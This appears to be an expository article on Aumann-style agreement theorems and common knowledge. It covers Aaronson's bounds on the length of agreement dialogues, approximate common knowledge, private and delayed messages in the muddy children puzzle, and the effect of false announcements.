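The square of a probability cannot exceed 1, so the expected squared changes of the whole dialogue add up to at most 1. If an announcement has a probability above δ of differing from the last one by more than ε, its expected squared change is more than δε², so there are fewer than 1/(δε²) such announcements. Aaronson compares the process to a random walk between 0 and 1 with steps of size ε, which reaches one of the ends after about 1/ε² steps.

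In the six-state card example, once either agent has said 0 or 1, both agents keep repeating that number.

| Announcement | Speaker | Average square afterwards | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 12/48 | – |
| 1 | Bob | 16/48 | 4/48 |
| 2 | Ann | 18/48 | 2/48 |
| 3 | Bob | 20/48 | 2/48 |
| 4 | Ann | 21/48 | 1/48 |
| 5 | Bob | 21/48 | 0 |

The limit of 1 can be lowered. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the average square cannot exceed the average announcement, which is always the prior probability p. The squared changes therefore add up to at most p − p², which is never more than 1/4. This reduces the 1,000 announcements to 250. In the card example, p is 1/2, so the average square could rise to at most 24/48. It stops at 21/48 because neither agent can tell 5 from 6.

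Suppose that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90. Aaronson draws the surprising conclusion from the averaging step that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be, on average, 90 per cent. This is true for Cass, who knows only what the two have said, but Alice may know more. In the second raffle, for example, the expert says 3/4 although she knows that Bob will answer 1/4. The bound still holds, because its proof uses only Cass's point of view.

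### What the bound does not promise

The probability 1 − δ is an average over the prior. In the standoff with 100 pairs of states, the eighth announcement differs from the seventh with probability 3/32, so the agents are already close enough if ε and δ are both 0.1. But if the number is 199, they are still saying 1/3 and 1/2 after 190 announcements. Aaronson conjectures that for some problems, coming within ε in every state takes a number of bits proportional to the length of the agents' private information, whatever protocol they use. The guarantee also doesn't help if the common prior is badly wrong, since the true state may then be one that both agents consider negligible.

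Near-agreement may also be temporary. Suppose that Ann and Bob hold 100 independent bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Ann sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob the even-numbered ones. The probability of the event given all the bits is

$$0.5 + 0.001\,(b_1 + b_1b_2 + \dots + b_1b_2\cdots b_{99}) + 0.4\,b_1b_2\cdots b_{100}.$$

As in the three-bit example, each announcement reveals one more bit. From the second to the ninety-ninth, each number differs from the one before by 0.001, but the hundredth differs by 0.4. The squared-change argument limits how many large disagreements a dialogue can contain, but not how late the last one can occur.

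The agents' estimates also need only be close to each other. With two fair dice, the agents agree perfectly from the start on a number that pooling their information would always change. This explains how the bound can be independent of the amount of private information. Aaronson points out that agents who had to estimate the actual value of a random function of two n-bit strings to within 0.1 would need to exchange on the order of n bits.

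### Two bits per message

A probability can have infinitely many digits, so even a few announcements might require a lot of communication. Aaronson rules this out with a second protocol, in which the speaker says only "high", "low" or "medium". The speaker says "high" if his or her own probability is more than ε/4 above Cass's current probability, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Both agents can work out Cass's probability because it depends only on what they have said in public.

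If Ann and Bob are more than ε apart, at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from Cass. When that agent says "high", Cass's new probability is an average of numbers that all exceed her old one by more than ε/4, so she moves up by more than ε/4. Each large disagreement therefore still uses up part of a limited total, but the proof has to track three average squares instead of one because Cass no longer adopts the speaker's exact number. The number of messages is at most 3,072/(δε²), or about three million when δ and ε are both 0.1. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

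The moving threshold matters. With a fixed threshold of one half, the agents in the three-bit example could not detect the gap between them.

The later *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adapts this protocol by limiting the average squared gap between the agents, instead of using ε and δ separately. The whole conversation then takes on the order of 1/ε bits.

### How close the dialogue comes to the bound

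Aaronson also describes a problem in which repeating one's expected value is slow. Ann holds n signs x₁, x₂, … and Bob holds n signs y₁, y₂, …, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. They want to estimate

$$\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon\,(x_1 + x_1y_1 + y_1x_2 + x_2y_2 + \dots + x_ny_n).$$

Ann's first number reveals x₁. Bob can then work out x₁y₁, which changes his estimate by 2ε, and his reply reveals y₁. Ann can then work out y₁x₂, which changes her estimate by 2ε, and so on. Each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size, until all 2n signs have been revealed.

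The quantity has to stay between 0 and 1, so Aaronson cuts off values outside this range and keeps n small enough that the cut-off rarely matters. The number of announcements is then of order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)), which grows almost as fast as the upper bound as ε shrinks. But for ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, the example guarantees only about 1,900 announcements, while the upper bound is two million.

For the same problem, Aaronson proposed an "attenuated" protocol with only two short messages. Each agent sends their first k signs, but replaces the i-th sign with a coin toss with probability i/k, so the first sign is fairly reliable and the last is pure noise. The idea is that reducing reliability gradually leaves less disagreement than stopping abruptly. If reliability drops in k steps of 1/k, and each step adds disagreement equal to the square of its size, the total disagreement is only 1/k.

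The calculation mistakenly treats the listener's estimate of a noisy sign as a scaled-down version of the true sign. A coin toss often shows the wrong sign, and the estimate then has the wrong sign too. For δ = 1/2, Aaronson's formula gives k ≈ 11. If we account for the wrong signs, the root-mean-square gap after the two messages is almost 5ε, although the agents were only 2ε apart before the first message. The problem therefore shows that repeating one's expected value can take a long time, but it remains unproved that this protocol does better.

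The article's best lower bound for all protocols is far smaller, of order log(1/ε) bits from each agent. It comes from an example in which two agents each know one of two large random numbers and want to estimate the average of the two numbers.

### More agents and less computing power

The squared-change argument extends to N agents who speak publicly in a fixed order. If two numbers in the same round differ by more than ε, the changes between them, of which there are at most N − 1, have squares that add up to more than ε²/(N − 1). So the number of rounds in which this happens with probability above δ is less than

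$$\frac{N-1}{4\delta\varepsilon^2},$$

which is 500 for three agents at 0.1 and 0.1. Aaronson treats the harder case in which each message goes to a single neighbour in a network. The agents pass their numbers outward from one central agent and then back in, over and over. If a message needs at most d steps to get from any agent to any other, every pair comes within ε after a number of messages of order Nd²/(δε²).

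A short conversation is little use if the agents can't calculate what to say next. With 10,000 bits of relevant information, an agent would have to average over up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Agents could avoid this work by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/3, but that would not count as reaching agreement. Aaronson therefore requires that an observer with unlimited computing power, who sees the true state and the whole transcript, be almost unable to tell the agents from perfect reasoners.

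He assumes that each agent can evaluate the quantity in any given state and can draw random samples from the states that either agent would consider possible at the start. Ann draws K states that she considers possible. For each of these, she draws K states that Bob would consider possible in that state. For each of those, she draws K states that she herself would consider possible, and so on, building a tree with one level for every message in the conversation. She estimates her own expected value from this tree, giving more weight to branches that fit the messages so far.

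Sampling leaves small errors, which could change Ann's message when her true value is right at the border between two messages. Aaronson therefore has all agents, including perfect reasoners, add random noise of at most ε/40 to what they say, so that a small error only slightly changes the probability of each message. Even with this noise, 2/(δε²) messages are enough.

The amount of computation does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even with ε = δ = 1/2, it exceeds 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls to the two basic operations. Aaronson expected later work to reduce this, partly because real people, unlike his agents, can probably sample from what is still possible after a conversation has begun. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) takes a different approach by replacing full Bayesian reasoning with calibration, which roughly means that the agents' predictions must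 be right on average.

### Probabilities that converge but never arrive

Aaronson assumes finitely many states, but the squared-change argument also works with infinitely many. Nielsen (1984), in *Common knowledge, communication, and convergence of beliefs*, had already extended the theorem of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis to arbitrary probability spaces. If Ann measures a temperature that can be any real number, each of her cells may have probability zero, so she cannot calculate a posterior by dividing by the cell's probability. Nielsen therefore describes an agent's information as the collection of events for which the agent knows whether they occurred. He proved that if each agent eventually learns every probability the other has held, their probabilities converge to the same limit with probability 1.

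When Ann and Bob take turns in public, their announcements alternate within the sequence of Cass's probabilities. Each number in this sequence is the average of its possible successors. By a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, such a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, so Ann's and Bob's announcements have the same limit.

They may never reach it. Suppose that Ann and Bob hold infinitely many fair bits, with Ann again seeing the odd-numbered ones and Bob the even-numbered ones, and the probability of the event given all the bits is

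$$\frac12 + \frac14 b_1 + \frac18 b_1b_2 + \frac1{16} b_1b_2b_3 + \dots$$

If all the bits are +1, the announcements are 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. Whatever the bits are, each announcement reveals one more bit and differs from the one before, so no finite number of announcements brings the two agents to the same probability. After all the finite stages they know every bit, and they agree at stage ω. But if a gap of 0.1 is acceptable, three announcements are enough, much as Parikh's players could stop early by accepting a small risk.

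The words "with probability 1" leave room for exceptions, such as the never-converging dialogues of Di Tillio and colleagues.

### How nearly common knowledge

Agents who stop when they are close enough usually lack common knowledge of their probabilities. If they had it, the probabilities would be equal. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* measures how far they fall short, using two fractions, here called d and e. An event A is approximately common knowledge on an event B if:

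- for each agent, some union of that agent's cells differs from B by at most a fraction d of B's probability;
- at most a fraction e of B's probability lies outside A.

With d = e = 0, each agent can recognise B exactly and B implies A, which is ordinary common knowledge. If the agents' probabilities for some event are approximately common knowledge in this sense, and 3d + 2e is at most 1, the probabilities differ by at most

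$$\frac{2d+e}{1+d}.$$

For example, before anyone speaks in the six-state card game, Ann would say 1/2 in every state, and Bob would say 1/3 in every state except state 1, which has probability 1/4. Let B contain all the states. Both agents can recognise B, so d = 0 and e = 1/4. By the theorem, their estimates differ by at most 1/4. The actual gap is 1/6.

The theorem also covers agents who reveal only a range for their probabilities. Because the ranges overlap, it can be common knowledge that Ann's probability is between 20 and 40 per cent and Bob's is between 35 and 60, but it could not be common knowledge that hers is below 40 and his is above 50. Aumann's averaging argument proves this too, since the event's probability given the cell of the meet must lie in both ranges.

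Suppose Ann and Bob keep reporting to each other their probabilities for an event with prior probability 1/2, over a noisy channel that adds an error with variance at most s to every report. The mean squared gap between their limiting probabilities is then at most √s. For example, an error with a standard deviation of one percentage point could leave a typical gap of up to ten points. The bound holds even if the error is the same every time. If the errors have mean zero and are independent of each other and of everything else, Ann and Bob can average them out over many reports, and their probabilities converge to the same limit.

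### When being close is not enough for a decision

People often need to choose an action, and agreeing approximately most of the time may be of little help with that. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who share a goal and announce which action looks best to them. In one example, which resembles the consecutive numbers puzzle, Ann and Bob each receive a number from 1 to 100, and the two numbers are either equal or consecutive. Each equal pair has weight 1.5 and each consecutive pair, in either order, has weight 1. In every round, both say at the same time whether they think the numbers are equal or different.

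If Ann has a number between 2 and 99, she says "different", because the two possible consecutive pairs have a total weight of 2 and the one equal pair has a weight of 1.5. If she has 1 or 100, only one consecutive pair is possible, with a weight of 1, so she says "equal". When both say "different", everyone can rule out 1 and 100. Now 2 and 99 are at the ends, and the process repeats. If both have 50, they wrongly say "different" for 49 rounds and then say "equal" in the fiftieth.

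The conversation takes about 25 rounds on average, and this average grows in proportion to the highest possible number. Yet two bits would be enough for any range. If each person says whether their number is odd, they know the answer, because one of two consecutive numbers is always odd and the other even.

Announcing exact probabilities would not help, since Ann would say 3/7 for every number except those at the ends, where she would say 3/5. In any round, the chance that exactly one of the two people has a number at an end is about 1 per cent. Their probabilities are therefore within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.99 in every round, which satisfies Aaronson's condition. But the numbers are equal in more than two-fifths of cases, and in those cases the two people will usually have agreed on the wrong answer for many rounds.

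Bedaywi and colleagues call an agreement lasting if no further announcement could change it, which is the same as consensus. A lasting agreement can be inaccurate. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a random digit and must name the last digit of the sum. Given either digit alone, all ten answers are equally likely. If a correct 0 earns a slightly larger reward than any other correct answer, both say 0 from the start, neither learns anything about the other's digit, and they are right one time in ten.

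There is a limit to how bad it can get. If c bits of well-chosen communication would be enough for two agents to earn an expected reward of α, and rewards are never negative, a lasting agreement earns at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2^{c/2}}.$$

Eight bits are enough to exchange two digits, so the guarantee for the sum is one correct answer in sixteen. The paper also shows how to find a better code in a reasonable time. If c is small, the code's length depends on c and on how much reward the agents are willing to lose, but not on how many different things they might have observed.

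### Many questions without a common prior

All these bounds on disagreement assume a common prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops it, because an AI system can hardly be expected to share a prior with everyone who uses it. The aim is to find out how long people and AI systems would need to agree on many objectives at once. For N agents and M questions with at most D states each, Nayebi gives an upper bound on the number of messages of order

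$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The first term accounts for messages that refine the agents' partitions until their posteriors fit some common prior, so the number of states matters again. The second term adapts Aaronson's bound.

The proof assumes that as long as the agents disagree, their messages will keep refining someone's partition. Galanis's asset example already showed that this can fail. In a simpler counterexample, Ann and Bob have no private information, and her prior probability for an event is 1/3 while his is 2/3. Neither has anything to reveal, so they stay 1/3 apart however long they talk, which means that no bound of this kind can hold for all priors.

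Nayebi also gives a lower bound of order MN² log(1/ε) bits, using problems in which each agent holds one number and all want to estimate the sum. Nayebi gets this bound by adding up what each pair of agents would have to exchange. But a public announcement informs every other agent at once. If all N agents announce their numbers precisely enough, the total for one question is of order N log(N/ε) bits, far below N² for large groups. The factor M is more secure, because what the agents say about one question does not help them with an unrelated one.

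## Private messages, delays and untruthful announcements

The muddy children's father speaks to all of them at once. Suppose he instead sends each child a separate letter that says "At least one of you is muddy." The children know that he is sending everyone the same letter and that every letter will arrive eventually, but nobody knows when the others get theirs. Once a day, he asks those who know that they are muddy to step forward.

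If only Ann is muddy, she sees no other muddy face, so she steps forward on the day her letter comes. If Ann and Bob are both muddy, neither ever steps forward. Ann reasons that if she were clean, Bob would step forward as soon as he had his letter. When he stays put, either she is muddy or his letter is late, and she can never rule out a late letter. This is true even if all the letters came on the first day, because she doesn't know that they did. *Cheating husbands and other stories* (Moses, Dolev and Halpern, 1986) proved that nobody ever steps forward if two or more are muddy. Its story is about wives whose queen orders them to shoot unfaithful husbands, and van Ditmarsch retells it with children.

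A state must now record the day each letter arrives as well as who is muddy. Each silent day rules out the states in which Bob is the only muddy child and already has his letter, but not those in which his letter comes later. So Ann learns something every day, but after any finite number of days infinitely many states in which only Bob is muddy remain. As in Parikh's number game, these would all be gone at stage ω, because every letter arrives on some finite day. Two muddy children would then step forward at stage ω, and three at ω + 1.

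### Letters with a deadline

Suppose it is common knowledge that every letter arrives within b days, counting the day of sending as the first, but the letters carry no date. If Ann sees only Bob muddy, his letter arrives at most b − 1 days after hers, and he would step forward that day if he were the only muddy child. So if he has not stepped forward after b days, counting the day her letter arrived as the first, she knows that she is muddy too. Each additional muddy face a child sees adds b days, because each step of the reasoning has to allow for a letter that arrives another b − 1 days later.

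If the letters are dated, the children need to make this allowance only once. Everyone knows that everyone has a letter by day b, so from then on the children can reason as if their father had spoken to them all that day. If n children are muddy, with n ≥ 2, the muddy children step forward on day b + n − 1.

The table shows what happens with ten muddy children when b is 7 and all the letters in fact arrive on the first day.

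| How the father tells the children | Day on which the muddy children step forward |
|---|---|
| Aloud, to all of them | 10 |
| Dated letters that take at most 7 days | 16 |
| Undated letters that take at most 7 days | 64 |
| Letters with no deadline | never |

In every row, each child has read or heard the same sentence on day one. The rows differ only in what the children know about its delivery. It would still take 64 days if each child secretly found out when the letters were sent, because none of them would know that the others had found out.

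When undated letters arrive on different days, some muddy children never learn that they are muddy. Suppose that letters take at most two days, Ann's comes on Monday, and she sees only Bob muddy. On Tuesday he steps forward. His letter may have come on Tuesday, when he saw no muddy faces, or on Sunday, when he saw that Ann was muddy. In the second case, he waited through Sunday and Monday for her to step forward, and when she didn't, he concluded that he was muddy too. Ann never finds out which happened, so she never learns whether she is muddy.

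Moses and colleagues solve this by making each child wait between finding out that they are muddy and stepping forward. With a one-day wait, Bob steps forward by Wednesday if he is the only muddy child, and no earlier than Thursday if Ann is muddy too. In general, the shortest wait that separates the two cases is b − 1 days.

Knowing the order of delivery can help or hurt. Suppose a letter with no deadline passes from child to child in an order they all know. When the last muddy child gets it, she knows the other muddy children have already had it, so if she sees k muddy faces, she steps forward k days later. The other muddy children never step forward, but if the order weren't known, nobody would.

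With dated letters, however, a known order can leave a child in doubt who would otherwise have found out. Suppose letters sent on Sunday arrive on Sunday or Monday. Bob is the only muddy child Ann sees, and he comes after her in the order. He steps forward on Monday. He may have received his letter that day and seen no muddy faces. Or he may have received it on Sunday, known that Ann already had hers, and drawn his conclusion from her silence that day. If he hadn't known the order, he would have had to wait until Tuesday in the second case, so Ann could have told the two cases apart.

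### Messages that go round in a circle

Private messages can cause trouble even when everyone knows exactly when they arrive. Ann, Bob and Dora sit in a circle, each wearing a red, white or blue hat that only the other two can see. Ann sends messages only to Bob, Bob only to Dora, and Dora only to Ann. Under their rule, anyone who knows every hat but one sends the colour of the hat just before the unknown one, following the direction of the messages. Ann therefore tells Bob the colour of Dora's hat, Bob tells Dora the colour of Ann's, and Dora tells Ann the colour of Bob's.

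Each listener can already see the hat being described, so nobody ever learns anything. If Ann's hat is red, Bob's is white and Dora's is blue, then Ann says "blue", Bob says "red" and Dora says "white" forever.

The three are like-minded, since the rule depends only on what a person knows. The rule can also satisfy the sure-thing property. If an event divides into non-overlapping cells that all call for the same colour, the message for the whole event can be that colour. For any other event, the message can be a full description of what the speaker knows. This works unless some event divides into "red" cells in one way and into "white" cells in another.

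No event does. Each state in such an event would need both a red and a white hat. Suppose that one of the event's "red" cells is Ann's, so that Dora's hat is red. Ann's hat could be red too, so Bob's must be white. Ann's hat could also be blue, and in that state only Dora would say "white". But Dora can't see her own hat, so her cell includes a state in which it is blue, and in that state nobody has a red hat. The same argument works for the other cells and colours.

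Like-mindedness and the sure-thing property are therefore not enough when messages travel only one way. Parikh and Krasucki studied this kind of communication in 1990, in a setting where people exchange messages according to an agreed protocol. As *Communication, consensus and order. Who wants to speak first ?* summarises their result, the people eventually reach a consensus if the protocol is fair and the message function is convex. Fairness means, roughly, that everyone's messages keep reaching everyone else, directly or through others. Convexity means that the message for the union of two disjoint events is a weighted average of the messages for each, which is true of probabilities but not of colours.

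The squared-change argument shows why convexity helps. Suppose the three send probabilities round the circle until nobody learns anything more. Bob then knows Ann's number, so over all the states in which she says v, his own numbers average v. The average square of his numbers therefore equals the average square of hers plus the average squared gap between them. The same holds for Dora compared with Bob, and for Ann compared with Dora. The average square cannot fall at any step, and it returns to its starting value after a full circle, so all three gaps are zero.

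In *Protocols forcing consensus*, Krasucki (1996) kept the sure-thing property and instead restricted who talks to whom. Crescenzi's requirement of two-way channels generalises these restrictions. In the hat game, one two-way channel is enough. If Bob sends his message to Ann as well as to Dora, Ann learns the colour of her own hat. She then knows all three colours and tells Bob, who tells Dora.

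Ann's problem in the original circle is that she doesn't know what Bob is saying to Dora. *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus* shows more generally that, contrary to earlier claims, a fair protocol may fail to make people's messages common knowledge. It proposes that people pass on, along with their own message, the latest message they know of from everyone else. Dora would then tell Ann that Bob said "red", and Ann would know her colour without any new line of communication.

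These results assume that everyone knows who talks to whom. *On consensus through communication without a commonly known protocol* (Voorneveld and Tsakas, 2011) shows that even a little private information about the protocol can prevent consensus forever.

Parikh and Krasucki also suggested that people might reach agreement without its being common knowledge. According to *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Noisy Communication*, Weyers proved in 1992 that this cannot happen in their model, where agreement in every state is always common knowledge. *Comment on Consensus without Common Knowledge* (1996) makes it possible by including the time in the state. People may then agree without knowing whether the others have received the latest message.

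### Why uncertain delays prevent common knowledge

Ann sends Bob a message that says either yes or no. It takes one or two seconds to arrive, and he cannot tell when she sent it. After two seconds, she knows that he has it. But he may have only just received it, so he thinks she may have sent it one second ago and still be unsure whether it has arrived. After three seconds, she knows that he has ruled this out, but he may not know that she knows. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so the levels never all hold at once.

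Halpern and Moses discovered that no new common knowledge can arise if nobody can be sure that two things happened at the same instant. This is because common knowledge is self-evident, so everyone involved has to become aware of it at the same instant.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) prove in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that more messages don't help, however long the conversation. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a clock, but neither knows how far apart the two clocks are. In one history, messages to Bob take two seconds and messages to Ann take one. In a second history, messages to Bob take one second, messages to Ann take two, and Ann's clock starts one second later. Everything happens to Bob at the same times in both histories. Everything happens to Ann one second later in the second history, but her clock is also one second behind, so neither can tell the two histories apart.

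Liang's ant can now jump from the present moment in the first history to the same moment in the second, because Bob cannot tell them apart. It can then jump to the first history one second earlier, because Ann cannot tell those two moments apart. Each pair of jumps takes it back one second, so it can eventually reach a moment before the conversation began. Anything that was not common knowledge then can therefore never become common knowledge, even if Ann and Bob tell each other everything they know.

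Even arbitrarily short delays can prevent common knowledge. Strictly speaking, nothing said in a video call becomes common knowledge, because the internet connection is never perfectly regular. A handshake doesn't make a deal common knowledge either, because the time nerves take to carry signals varies slightly. Yet people in such situations behave as if they had common knowledge. If Ann and Bob exchange probabilities with small delays, they still end up with the same probability.

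The problem disappears if everyone shares a clock and knows the longest possible delay, as with the father's dated letters. Ben-Zvi and Moses, in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, show that under these conditions messages to separate people can create common knowledge, and so can silence. For example, Ann might agree to send Bob and Dora a message every minute until she learns a certain fact. If messages take at most five minutes, then five minutes after she first skips a message, both will know that she has learned it.

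In this setting, enough levels of mutual knowledge can even guarantee common knowledge. Suppose that the members of a group of g people constantly send each other everything they know, and an event took place d time steps ago. If "everyone knows that everyone knows …" holds to

$$(g-1)(d-1)+2$$

levels, then the event is common knowledge. For three people five steps later, this is ten levels, and nine would not always be enough. The bound depends on everyone constantly sharing everything. With other protocols, any number of levels can hold after a single round of messages without common knowledge.

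### Common knowledge at different times

Gonczarowski and Moses think the fault lies in the standard definition, which requires everyone to know the same things at the same time. They instead tie each person's knowledge to an event in that person's life. In their sense, a message is common knowledge if Ann knows when she sends it that Bob will know it when he receives it, that he will then know that she knew this when she sent it, and so on. When nothing changes over time, this is the same as the usual definition.

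Common knowledge in this sense requires that in every possible history, a message is either both sent and received or neither. A note carried by a pigeon that takes seven or eight hours therefore becomes common knowledge if the pigeon always arrives. If the pigeon might get lost, the note can be sent without being received, so it does not become common knowledge.

Suppose that two generals must attack a city together at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. At noon, one learns that conditions are good and sends a messenger, who takes between one and two hours to reach the other. Neither general has a clock. The good conditions are not common knowledge before sundown under the old definition, and generals who waited for common knowledge in that sense would never attack. Under the new definition, the conditions are common knowledge between the first general when he sends the messenger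 and the second general when the messenger arrives. It makes sense for them to start preparing at those respective times.

Aumann's theorem still holds with the new kind of common knowledge. Ann's knowledge when she sends the message partitions the possible histories, and so does Bob's when he receives it. The new common knowledge corresponds to the meet of these two partitions, so the averaging argument works as before. If Ann's and Bob's probabilities at those moments are common knowledge in the new sense, they are equal.

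The theorem applies only to questions whose answer does not change in the meantime. If Ann writes "It is certainly raining today" on a wet Monday and Bob reads her note on a sunny Tuesday, her probability of rain today is 1 and his is 0. Both numbers can be common knowledge in the new sense, because "today" means a different day for each of them. The theorem would apply to the question of whether it rained on Monday.

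Gonczarowski and Moses also show that delayed dialogues reach this kind of common knowledge after finitely many messages, if there are finitely many initial possibilities and each message includes enough information about its timing. An email reply that quotes the previous message would be enough, since it shows when both messages were written. After a full round trip, both people know the total time the two messages took to arrive, which leaves only finitely many combinations of delays. The usual argument for finite partitions then applies.

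If the children's letters have no deadline but are sure to arrive, then by the new definition the children have common knowledge that someone is muddy, each from the time they open their letter. Two muddy children will still never step forward. Ann can't learn from Bob's silence unless she knows whether it came before or after he opened his letter, and the new definition leaves out such comparisons of time by design.

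### False announcements

The children's reasoning also depends on everyone following the rules. Suppose the father has spoken publicly and only Ann is muddy, but she fails to step forward in the first round. Bob and Dora each conclude that their own face must be muddy, and both wrongly step forward in the second round. Ann's failure to step forward was a false announcement, and it removed the true state from the public event, which an honest announcement never does.

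The mere possibility of disobedience can stop the process. Moses and colleagues consider a group in which everyone obeys but nobody is sure of this. If Ann and Bob are muddy, Ann cannot tell whether Bob stays put because she is muddy or because he is disobedient, so she stays put too, and Bob does the same for the same reason. The father can fix this by announcing that at least one *obedient* child is muddy. If Ann were clean, that child would have to be Bob, and he would step forward in the first round. Ann can therefore infer from his staying put that she is muddy. By the usual induction, all the obedient muddy children step forward in round m, where m is the number of muddy children, including any disobedient ones.

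When people announce probabilities, whether a lie works can depend on its timing. In the six-state card game, the true number is 5, and Ann's honest answer on each of her first two turns is 1/2. If she says 0 on her first turn, only state 2 remains. Bob knows the number is at least 4, so he realises something is wrong. If she is honest on her first turn and says 0 on her second, only state 4 remains. Bob has no reason to doubt this, and he becomes wrongly certain that the number is even.

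Bob may learn nothing from Ann's announcement if he knows that she has something to gain. Suppose she knows whether a raffle ticket wins and wants to sell it to him. If she were honest, she would say 1 for a winning ticket and 0 for a losing one, and Bob would learn whether it wins. But if she profits from the sale either way, she will say 1 in both cases, so Bob can't rule out any states.

When two people only want to find out the truth, a false announcement can sometimes help them more than an honest one. If Ann and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own result, they can honestly repeat 1/6 forever without learning whether their rolls match. Suppose instead that Ann has rolled a 4 and says "40 per cent". Both know that this cannot be her real probability, so Bob looks for another meaning and may guess that she rolled a 4. If he is right, he knows whether the dice match and can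 tell her. Christina Pawlowitsch gave an example of this kind in 2021.

Bob has to guess what Ann means unless they have agreed on a code beforehand. Moses and colleagues give a code for the muddy children that takes at most three rounds, however many of them are muddy. Translated from gunshots into claps, it works as follows:

1. Every child who sees a number of muddy faces divisible by three claps, except that a child who sees none steps forward.
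2. If there was a clap, the children who see 2, 5, 8, … muddy faces step forward. If the first round was silent, those who see 1, 4, 7, … do.
3. If nobody has stepped forward yet, the children who clapped do so now. If nobody clapped either, everyone steps forward.

Suppose ten of twelve children are muddy. Each muddy child sees nine muddy faces, so they clap. The two clean children see ten, so they do nothing, and no one steps forward in the second round. In the third, the ten who clapped step forward, seven rounds sooner than if the children could only step forward or stay put. No code of this kind can guarantee fewer than three rounds.
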